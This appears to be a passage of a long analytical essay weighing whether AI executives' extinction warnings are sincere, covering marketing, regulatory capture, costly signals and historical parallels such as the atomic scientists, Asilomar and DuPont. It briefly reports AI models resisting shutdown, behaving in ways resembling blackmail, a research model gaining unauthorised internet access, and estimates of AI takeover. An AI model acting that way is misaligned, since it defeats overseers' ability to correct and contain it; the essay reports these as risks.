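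But if talk of extinction sold AI, more companies would use it. Most large technology firms play down the risk instead. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Nadella told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Huang puts the chance of catastrophe at zero. All four run or founded companies that profit when customers believe AI is powerful. OpenAI's history also fits the accusation badly, because Altman spoke less about extinction as the company's need for money grew.

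Alexander adds that people with no AI company to promote are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The survey shows that people can hold this fear without having shares to sell, though worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, and the results don't show what any particular executive believes.

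The argument from other companies' silence has a gap, because Microsoft and Amazon already had customers, while Anthropic was a newcomer that had to stand out. A reputation for caution is most valuable when competitors don't have one. Ortutay calls AI's enormous risk and potential together, in some ways, Anthropic's "main selling point". But Anthropic is mostly selling its own trustworthiness with these warnings. A business that reads about models resisting shutdown, or behaving in ways "resembling blackmail", has a reason to buy less AI from anyone. Advertising may well explain how and when Anthropic presents the danger, but it poorly explains why its founders were talking about the danger before they had a company.

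### Regulatory capture, from Andreessen to Sacks

The second accusation is that leaders exaggerate the danger to win rules that hurt their rivals. The investor Marc Andreessen made this accusation in a June 2023 essay, using an old comparison with the American ban on alcohol. "Baptists" sincerely wanted the ban, while "bootleggers" wanted it because they could profit from illegal sales. He cast the heads of some AI companies as bootleggers, who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved suppliers from competition.

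Others were more specific that October. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told an Australian newspaper that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. LeCun named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei and accused them of lobbying for regulatory capture. The accusers had interests too, which is a reason to check their argument but not to dismiss it. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, and LeCun's employer, Meta, was releasing its models openly.

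In October 2025, David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He made his best case in July 2026, when he argued that labeling Chinese open models as products of intellectual property theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). American companies, including Thinking Machines and the coding startup Cursor, had built on one of these models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if such companies had to stop.

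Sacks went further in September, telling CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). That suggestion is hard to believe. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in Anthropic shares by leaving. On the day those shares began trading, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026).

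Proving that a leader is sincere would not disprove regulatory capture. Amodei can fear extinction and also prefer, perhaps without noticing, the rules that suit Anthropic. A better test is whom each rule would restrict. Safety tests for the most expensive models fall first on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI fought such a law in California in 2024, which would be odd if it were seeking regulation for its own benefit. The accusation is much stronger for chip export controls and limits on Chinese open models, which restrict Anthropic's competitors and place little burden on Anthropic.

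### Safety-washing

The third accusation, that companies issue warnings instead of acting on them, comes mostly from people who think the danger is real. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

Anthropic's own disclosures and release schedule lend these critics some support. The company said about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. It released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay on pacing. In the draft prospectus, it called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier".

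Anthropic's business plan is harder to explain. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have its models build better models, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In September Amodei had written that companies should pursue this approach very carefully, "if at all". The two statements are consistent only if Anthropic means to continue for as long as its rivals do.

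Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had also retreated from a promise to pause training on its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to do so if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The revised policy presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI, an AI governance research organization, largely accepted this reasoning and thought an honest policy was better than a promise nobody would keep. It also noted that many other companies had modeled their policies on Anthropic's.

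Kaplan's argument is reasonable, since a careful company that stops alone may leave the lead to a careless one. But every company in a race can make the same argument at any time, so companies can't use it to decide when to stop. An Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan a more hopeful version of the argument, saying the company can show others that it is possible to be careful and still succeed commercially.

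Sacks thinks the danger is exaggerated and Adler thinks Anthropic is dangerous, but Sacks ended up making a demand similar to Adler's. He argued that companies that want to slow down do not need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He is right about the law, because antitrust rules can prevent competitors from agreeing to wait but do not prevent one company from waiting on its own.

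### What the companies did after September

Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause some training before Amodei's essay appeared. The two companies did more in the following three months.

| Action | What the company gave up | Why it may reveal little about motives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI promise access for embedded evaluators, 12 September | Some secrecy, and control over bad news | The evaluators cannot stop a training run |
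| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | Eleven days of work on those models | A research model had gained limited internet access, so a company afraid only of lawsuits might also have paused |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, announced 30 November | An earlier start on its next product | Smaller-scale research continues, and the share sale was already over |
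| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, announced 30 November | Two weeks of faster research per model | It is an experiment, which the company can end |

Of these, the delay in pretraining is the best evidence. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept evaluators but would not slow its development alone. By delaying pretraining, the company did slow down alone, though only a little.

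Meanwhile the companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November. The releases broke no promise, because Amodei had asked for common limits and none existed, but customers would not have noticed any slowdown. Anthropic also suspended the general release of new frontier models only on 30 November, pending improvements to its filters against misuse.

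The AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments and work at other companies continue during the delay. The estimate is strong evidence against the hope that the delay would make the world much safer, but much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic was sincere, which depends on what the company gave up.

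That sum may also be small. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If releasing its next model six weeks late cost the company 5% of six weeks' revenue, it would lose about $390 million, or half a percent of what it had just raised from the public. The cost could be higher if customers switch to a competitor for good, or lower because Anthropic can use some of the idle chips to serve paying customers.

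### How much a costly act proves

Economists call an act a costly signal if it would require too great a sacrifice from someone who did not mean it. The difference between what a sincere person and an insincere one would be willing to give up matters more than the size of the sacrifice.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a leader sincerely fears a catastrophe. If 60% of sincere leaders warn the public, and 30% of insincere ones do so because they hope to gain from it, then hearing a warning should raise that chance to (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 67%. Now suppose that 30% of sincere leaders take some expensive step to reduce the danger, but only 5% of insincere leaders do. Seeing that step alone should raise the chance from 50% to 86% (0.15 ÷ 0.175). Both groups take the step less often than they warn, but it is stronger evidence of sincerity.

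A warning in a prospectus is weaker evidence of sincerity than either. If legal caution leads 90% of sincere leaders and 75% of insincere ones to include it, the warning raises the chance that a leader is sincere only from 50% to 55%. Failing to act is also weaker evidence of insincerity than critics tend to assume. Most sincere leaders in the example never take the expensive step, so a leader who doesn't take it still has a 42% chance of being sincere.

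Real acts are harder to judge as evidence of sincerity. A company that has just raised $81.3 billion can afford a six-week delay even if it wants only good publicity. If 15% of insincere leaders would do the same, the delay raises the chance that a leader is sincere to 67%, no more than the original warning did. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use was far more expensive, costing it billions of dollars in business by its own account. This suggests that Amodei will lose money over a principle, although the principle concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than human extinction.

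Individuals have sent some of the clearest signals. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. Alexander reports that this refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon's resignation is similar. It is very unlikely that the two men were trying to raise the price of AI stocks.

Anthropic's delay would be much better evidence that it believes its own warnings if the company extended it well beyond January while its rivals kept training. Mills reports that Anthropic has made $750 billion in computing commitments, and that some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. A long delay would therefore be expensive, and a company that did not believe its warnings would find the expense hard to justify.

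## Which dangers leaders name and which they leave out

Chief executives can choose which dangers to discuss in an interview, unlike in a prospectus, which has to list nearly every danger because omitting one can bring a lawsuit. The table compares what six leaders have said about nine dangers. "Stressed" means the leader made the danger a main point, and "mentioned" means he raised it briefly or only to dismiss it. Each entry gives one dated occasion.

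"Absent" is the least certain entry, because it means only that none of the statements compared here mentions the danger. Many of these statements come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and its earlier editions, which collect remarks about catastrophe and so tend to miss those about everyday harms.

| Danger | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis | Musk | Zuckerberg | Mensch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
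| Biological misuse | Stressed (Senate, July 2023) | Mentioned (Senate, May 2023) | Absent | Absent | Mentioned (podcast, 2024) | Mentioned, to doubt it (interview, 2024) |
| Cyberattack | Stressed (essay, June 2026) | Mentioned (newspaper essay, July 2024) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control | Stressed (essay, September 2026) | Stressed (memo, November 2026) | Stressed (interview, 2025) | Stressed (MIT, October 2014) | Mentioned, as theoretical (podcast, 2024) | Mentioned, to dismiss it (interview, 2024) |
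| Job loss | Stressed (television, May 2025) | Mentioned, to play it down (essay, September 2024) | Absent | Mentioned, as freedom from work (X, 2025) | Mentioned (essay, July 2025) | Absent |
| Concentration of power | Stressed (essay, January 2026) | Mentioned (blog, April 2026) | Absent | Absent in public | Stressed (podcast, 2024) | Stressed (newspaper, April 2024) |
| Authoritarian use | Stressed (essay, October 2024) | Stressed (newspaper essay, July 2024) | Absent | Absent | Mentioned (podcast, 2024) | Absent |
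| Military use | Mentioned (statement, February 2026) | Mentioned (Senate, May 2023) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Surveillance | Stressed (statement, February 2026) | Mentioned (newspaper essay, July 2024) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Harm to individual users | Mentioned (essay, January 2026) | Mentioned (essay, June 2025) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stressed (newspaper, June 2025) |

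Loss of control is the only danger that all six address. Amodei and Altman name all nine, but Amodei stresses more of them, including job loss. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to the Future of Life Institute. Hassabis appears in one row but is emphatic there, calling deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". Huang's column would be almost empty. He told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about AI and that it was no different from how a microwave works.

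### What the Future of Life Institute graded

The Future of Life Institute published two editions of its *AI Safety Index* in 2025. For the July edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on seven companies between March and June, and six outside experts graded it. The December edition added Alibaba Cloud and had eight reviewers.

One indicator measures how often, how specifically and how prominently a company and its leaders speak publicly about catastrophe, excluding technical papers and formal safety frameworks. In 2025 the institute concluded that Anthropic's leaders raised extreme risks regularly and without prompting, OpenAI's sometimes did, and Meta's rarely did. It also found that Altman was growing slightly more optimistic.

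The reviewers gave a single grade for "information sharing", which covers leaders' speech along with matters such as whether a company publishes the instructions it gives its models. The grades are poor evidence about what any one leader said. Anthropic got an A− and OpenAI a B in both 2025 editions, while Meta fell from a D to a D−.

The December edition found that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Zhipu had begun to speak more explicitly about existential risk, but no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent it. By July 2026 the best grade was a D+, and reviewers complained that Google's conduct on policy didn't match Hassabis's public messages.

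Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautioned that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk. The institute's choice of indicator reflects that focus. Leaders would get no credit for talking constantly about biased hiring software, and the institute had no indicator for military use until 2026.

### A compilation of executives' remarks

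Lovely's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk* concentrates on the largest technology companies, whose leaders' opinions he thought the press had neglected. He had no sampling rule and asked readers to send him anything he had missed, so the collection can show that a leader made a statement but not how often leaders make such statements.

What leaders say about a danger depends heavily on the question they are asked. In June 2023, Nadella said he was "not at all worried" about AGI when asked whether superintelligence would arrive. Four months earlier, when CBS asked him about "lights out for humanity", he said that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened. Broadcasters also shape what audiences hear. In April 2023, Pichai told *60 Minutes* that the downside of AI was that humanity might at some point lose control of it. The program's narrator then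 explained that this meant control over disinformation and fake images.

Lovely also found that in November 2024, when asked for his p(doom), Amodei said companies should measure risks in ways that barely disturb economic progress, and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". This is hard to reconcile with his other statements. Sixteen months earlier he had told the Senate in writing that a substantial slowdown might be necessary, and 22 months later he called for one.

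### What companies put in writing

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, provide better numbers, though for company documents rather than executives' speech. They collected 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model coded each relevant passage against a list of 24 AI risks, and people checked every classification. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognized the risk in any document, even without describing a response.

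| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies acknowledging it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% |
| Misalignment | 2% |
| Concentration of power | 0% |
| Companies or states racing at the expense of safety | 0% |

Another 32% acknowledged no AI risk at all. Of the 13 companies among the 100 that develop general-purpose models, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment. Saeri and colleagues compared the results with the judgments of 272 experts, who had ranked concentration of power and racing among the five most severe risks. The rank correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28), so the study found no sign that companies write more about worse dangers.

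The sample omits companies that had not gone public by December 2025, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The category of weapons and cyberattacks is also very broad, so it may group a bank's concern about hackers with a developer's concern about its own model.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) hand-coded 444 sentences about AI risk from American companies' annual reports to regulators. According to Saeri and colleagues' summary, the companies mostly raised legal and competitive concerns. A similar count of chief executives' speeches is hard to find. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) says there is still relatively little large-scale research on how people talk about AI.

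### Who gets the blame

Four of the six leaders in the first table stress loss of control, and only Amodei stresses biological misuse. A leader who wanted to avoid blame should prefer to talk about misuse, because most people will blame a terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen before they blame the developer, whereas if a model escapes control, they are likely to blame the developer that built it. Lovely's compilation has one clear example of a leader who has emphasized misuse over loss of control, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt.

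Company documents fit the theory better, since 35% acknowledge weapons and cyberattacks and 2% acknowledge misalignment. However, they acknowledge discrimination most often, and a company can't easily blame an outsider when its own software discriminates. Companies may simply write about harms that people can already sue them for.

Talk of losing control can also leave out the developer's responsibility. *Method, Mind, and Morality* cites an argument by Johnson and Verdicchio that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with that of the people who cause the harm. When Musk warned jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", he didn't mention a developer in that sentence. Amodei's well-known range of 10–25% doesn't assign blame either. As Lovely quotes him, it combined model failures, misuse, conflict between countries and society's inability to cope.

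Leaders who want to go faster can use fear of China to make their case. Altman used it to ask for data centers and power plants. Schmidt told Bloomberg one May that the United States was two or three years ahead, but by November he said the country had fallen behind and that a lead of a few months could matter greatly. Amodei responds to the same fear with a different policy, chip controls, and has also warned about abuses by democracies.

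Leaders tend to name dangers that their own company claims to solve, a broader pattern that fits more of the table. Zuckerberg said in 2024, when Meta was giving its models away, that he stayed up at night worrying about an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI. Mensch, who sells a European alternative to American AI, said in 2026 that the biggest near-term risk was AI's influence on how people think and vote. The weakness of this explanation is that a critic can find a commercial motive for almost any warning after it is made.

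Warnings that count against the speaker's own company are a better test. Amodei gave one when he called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk". Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, gave another in October 2025 by signing a Future of Life Institute statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it. His company has kept pursuing AGI, so signing has required little sacrifice from it so far.

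Christiano went further at a public lecture in November 2026. According to *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026), he said that building AI as fast as possible would create roughly a 50% chance of a takeover. He also saw perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misalignment would stop people from living normally, because they were dead, enslaved or suffering the side effects. He does not run OpenAI, which may make it easier for him to speak this openly.

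### Altman before two audiences in December 2024

That month Altman spoke at DealBook, a New York Times business conference, and predicted that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". He said that many of the safety concerns OpenAI and others had raised would arise during the long period between AGI and superintelligence, not at the moment of AGI.

When a Fox News interviewer asked Altman about AI telling humans that they were no longer in charge, he replied, "It doesn't seem to me to be where things are heading". Asked what would happen if the tool decided to take over, he compared AI to the internet and to society, which he considered already smarter than any one person. He thought people knew how to deal with such things as long as the playing field was reasonably level.

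Altman told the business audience that the danger would come later, but he told the television audience that things were not heading that way. He did not mention superintelligence, the stage at which he had placed the safety concerns, to Fox viewers, so anyone who watched only that interview missed the most important qualification.

The interviewer's questions explain part of the difference, because they mixed losing control with machines becoming sentient, and Altman answered partly about consciousness. Two interviews are also too few to establish a habit. But Altman made similar choices in May 2023, when he avoided the word "extinction" before the Senate and co-wrote a post about "existential risk" six days later.

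### Sarah Shoker's criticism

Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and left the company in June 2025. In September 2026, when the chief executives' warnings were widely reported, she told the Associated Press that the conversation had returned to existential risk "while deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today", ABC News reported. Her main example was military AI, which is already helping to kill people. She thought Silicon Valley was more comfortable discussing unproven threats than warfare, mass surveillance or the environmental effects of data centers.

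Shoker argued in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that when companies do discuss military work, they keep their rules vague to preserve "optionality". When she joined OpenAI in 2021, the company banned all military use. It changed the rule in 2024, and by February 2026 its models were part of a Pentagon drone swarm trial. OpenAI said the trial had to follow its usage policy, but compliance depended on whether a tool that processes voice commands counts as helping to build a weapon.

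Shoker also criticized Amodei's stand against the Pentagon. He had objected that models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, so better models could remove his objection. She pointed out that existing US policy requires appropriate human judgment over such weapons. His position might eventually allow more than the policy does, she said, though she hoped she had misunderstood him.

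The companies' replies to the Associated Press did not address military use. Anthropic said it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused some training. OpenAI's contracts do address the subject. *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the company has written bans on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance into its Pentagon work. Its human rights lead, Sarah Yager, has said that what the military could do with AI "keeps me up at night" (Forlini, *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead*, 2026). Such public remarks by staff weaken the charge that OpenAI avoids the subject. Altman has said less about it in the statements compared here. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham asked him about drones that select their own targets, and Altman answered that this should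 not be allowed but could be done.

Amodei has spoken about military use of AI partly because reporters asked. In June 2026, one pressed him about a strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he said he did not know how the military had used Claude, and that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. He sounded much less confident about this past event than he does when forecasting superintelligence.

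Shoker is right that leaders say little about military use, but it is harder to show that talk of extinction is the reason. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar objection to the claim that such talk lets executives dominate policy debates, since executives in many profitable industries try to do that. If talk of extinction were displacing talk of military use, leaders who dismiss extinction risk should say more about military use. Mensch dismisses the risk and says just as little about military use, while Mistral seeks defense contracts. Amodei talks about both extinction and military use.

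*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the stronger accusation that AI companies use speculative existential risks and a supposed arms race to justify faster military adoption under looser safety standards. Amodei's 2024 proposal that democracies use AI to gain military superiority fits part of this accusation, but in the statements compared here, Musk and Hassabis warn of extinction without arguing for faster military adoption. A simpler explanation for leaders' silence about the dangers of military AI is that armed forces are customers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped their bans on military work between 2024 and 2026, and a chief executive who dwelt on the dangers of that work would be criticizing a product the company now sells.

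## Warnings from leaders of earlier industries

Few chief executives have said that their main product might cause a catastrophe. The best-known warnings about earlier technologies came mostly from scientists, who could damage their careers by speaking but had no company to protect. Executives usually asked for rules after the public was already worried.

### The atomic scientists

In June 1945 the Manhattan Project, the secret American program to build an atomic bomb, was five weeks from its first test. Seven of its scientists in Chicago warned the government of a danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

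Their advice depended on whether countries could agree to control the weapon. If they could, the United States should first demonstrate the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island, because a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust an agreement needed. If they could not, they thought the United States should delay even a demonstration, since revealing the bomb would start an arms race. In both cases, they opposed an early attack without warning. They expected some people to argue for using the bomb because Congress would want a return on its money, and replied that the country had large stocks of poison gas and did not use them.

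In July Leo Szilard, a member of the same committee, and 69 colleagues petitioned the President not to use the bomb unless America had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them (Szilard, 1945, *A Petition to the President of the United States*). The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, which reproduces the *Szilard Petition*, notes that neither the President nor the Secretary of War saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Officials later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the lists were for retaliation.

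Other scientists disagreed with Szilard. In June four senior physicists, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, had written in the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the bomb, signed the report for the panel.

After the war Oppenheimer was the main drafter of *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which proposed putting an international agency in charge of the dangerous activities and leaving other research free. The United States took a revised version to the United Nations, which never adopted it. Oppenheimer also advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 the government revoked his security clearance.

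### The genetics moratorium

The biochemist Paul Berg joined bacterial genes to a virus that causes tumors in rodents. Some colleagues feared that bacteria carrying the viral DNA might escape and give people cancer. Berg later recalled that he began by deferring his experiments until he could be sure there was no risk.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), they admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen. The signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, whose laboratories had just carried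 out the first cloning experiment, so the pause would affect their own work too.

Every laboratory complied with the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and most of the scientists agreed to resume the research under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines the next year that matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. Some experiments required bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold the money.

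Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal. The moratorium therefore shows that scientists can stop work for several months because they suspect a disaster, but not that they can avert one. According to Distillations, when Berg was asked in 1977 whether he would do it again, he said he didn't know. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained that the conference had ignored the broader social and ethical implications, as quoted by Inf'OGM, a French site critical of genetic engineering. The narrow agenda probably made agreement easier.

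### Bill Joy's essay

Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer and software company, when he published *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired* magazine. Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines were more dangerous than bombs because they could copy themselves. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research, with inspections to check that they had.

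Sun did not sell any of the three technologies, so he was mostly asking other people to stop. But he worried that his own software tools might help build humanity's replacement. He wrote that he would be morally obliged to quit if he came to believe his work made the world worse, and he stayed at Sun for another three years.

In the essay, Joy wrote, "There is no profit in publicizing the dangers." Critics of today's AI companies suspect that there is. Joy also predicted that a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years, but none had come by 2020. His forecast that computers might support an intelligent robot by 2030 looks much more plausible.

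In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies were inevitable and that giving them up was hopeless, and he called for ethical guidelines and oversight. According to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing document, many experts dismissed Joy's fears as science fiction, though his essay had energized debate. In 2003 Congress ordered a study of the safeguards that nanotechnology might need, including for self-replicating machines and for its use in developing AI. Although Joy had asked for less research, the same law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, authorized about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years.

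Joy told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that his essay would have been less striking if he had proposed solutions. The Center for AI Safety left remedies out of its 2023 extinction statement for a similar reason. After the essay, Joy wrote a book of solutions but did not publish it because he was not satisfied with them.

### DuPont's promise to stop

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In June 1975, DuPont promised in a newspaper advertisement that if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". Greenpeace's critical case study *Du Pont* quotes the advertisement and a trade magazine's report that, two weeks after it appeared,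 the company's chairman called the theory "a load of rubbish".

DuPont helped pay for research but lobbied against regulation while the scientists worked. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company helped organize an industry lobby in 1980 and then stopped funding its own research on substitutes. That makes its promise harder to believe, because a company that expected to keep it would have wanted a replacement ready. In 1986, DuPont said that neither the market nor regulation had given it a reason to develop one. It now supported a worldwide limit on emissions and thought it could introduce alternatives in about five years with the right incentives.

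In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve CFC production. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, still refused senators' request to stop making CFCs. Later that month an international scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3%. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely. It set no deadline at first, then in 1991 chose 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991).

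DuPont said it had changed its position only because of the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think money mattered at least as much. CFCs had become barely profitable, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price and few rivals could make them. If sales volume fell by 70% and the price rose fivefold, revenue would grow by half (0.3 × 5 = 1.5). DuPont kept its promise 13 years late, by which time it had a new product to sell. But the ozone layer benefited whatever the motive, and Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for such alliances of "the green and the greedy".

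### Facebook asks for rules

In March 2019 Zuckerberg called for regulation of harmful content, elections, privacy and the transfer of users' data between services. Meyer (2019), in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet*, called this a "huge shift" and attributed it to the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and Europe's new privacy law. Facebook was also facing criticism because an attacker had livestreamed killings on it, according to DW's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg calls for internet regulation* (2019).

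Zuckerberg agreed with lawmakers that Facebook had too much power over speech. He suggested that outside bodies set standards and measure companies against them, and that every large service publish quarterly reports on harmful content. Facebook already published such reports and was already subject to European privacy law. In his full article, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *The internet needs new rules. Let's start in these four areas* (2019), he also called for a common framework instead of rules that differ "by country and state". OpenAI made a similar argument against state AI laws in 2025. Uniform rules are convenient for any large company, but how well they protect the public depends on how strict they are.

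### The tobacco companies' "Frank Statement"

Companies can also use a show of concern to delay action. In late 1953, after research linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at a New York hotel. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the meeting led to a research committee of that name, which the firm ran from one floor below its own offices. The committee's *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954) appeared in more than 400 newspapers.

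The cigarette companies pledged to pay for research, set up a committee, and appoint a respected scientist and a board of outside advisers. None of these pledges required them to sell fewer cigarettes, whatever the research found. AI leaders differ in that they say their product may be very dangerous, while the cigarette makers told customers theirs was safe. But it is still fair to ask an AI company that promises research or outside evaluators which result would make it stop.

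### Comparing the cases

These are famous episodes, so they can't show how often warnings succeed. They do show how differently the warnings were backed up.

| Warning | Timing | Costs accepted | Outside verification | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists, 1945–46 | After huge public investment, before anyone had used the bomb | Risk to their careers | Proposed international inspectors, never appointed | The United Nations did not adopt the control plan |
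| Geneticists, 1974–76 | Before large commercial investment | Months of their own research | An NIH committee | Guidelines backed by funding, but no act of Congress |
| DuPont, 1975–88 | After decades of sales | None at first; later the whole product, with costlier substitutes to sell | Independent scientists measured the ozone | The Montreal Protocol; the US ended production in 1996 |
| Joy, 2000 | Before most of the investment | Little | Proposed inspections, never created | A study, and more money for research |
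| Facebook, 2019 | After it had billions of users | Some control over content and data | Proposed outside standards bodies | A European law in 2022; no general US privacy law in the next five years |
| Tobacco companies, 1954 | After decades of mass sales | Money for research | Advisers the industry chose | Health warnings on US packs from 1966 |

The executives in earlier industries all spoke after their companies had made large investments, and none of them volunteered that the product might kill everyone. Altman and Amodei volunteered that warning while raising money to build the product. Amodei and Hassabis are also scientists, so they can judge the danger for themselves, as Franck could, but they have had far more power to act on it. Amodei, for example, delayed Anthropic's next model, while Franck could not have delayed the bomb.

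### How far the comparison with AI holds

The atomic scientists' experience is an uncomfortable precedent for the argument for building AI first, because a dangerous project may easily outlast the rivalry that justified starting it. Franck and colleagues wrote that the compelling reason for making the bomb so quickly was fear that Germany would get it, but the project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, and the race now has several more competitors, any of which can serve as the reason to continue.

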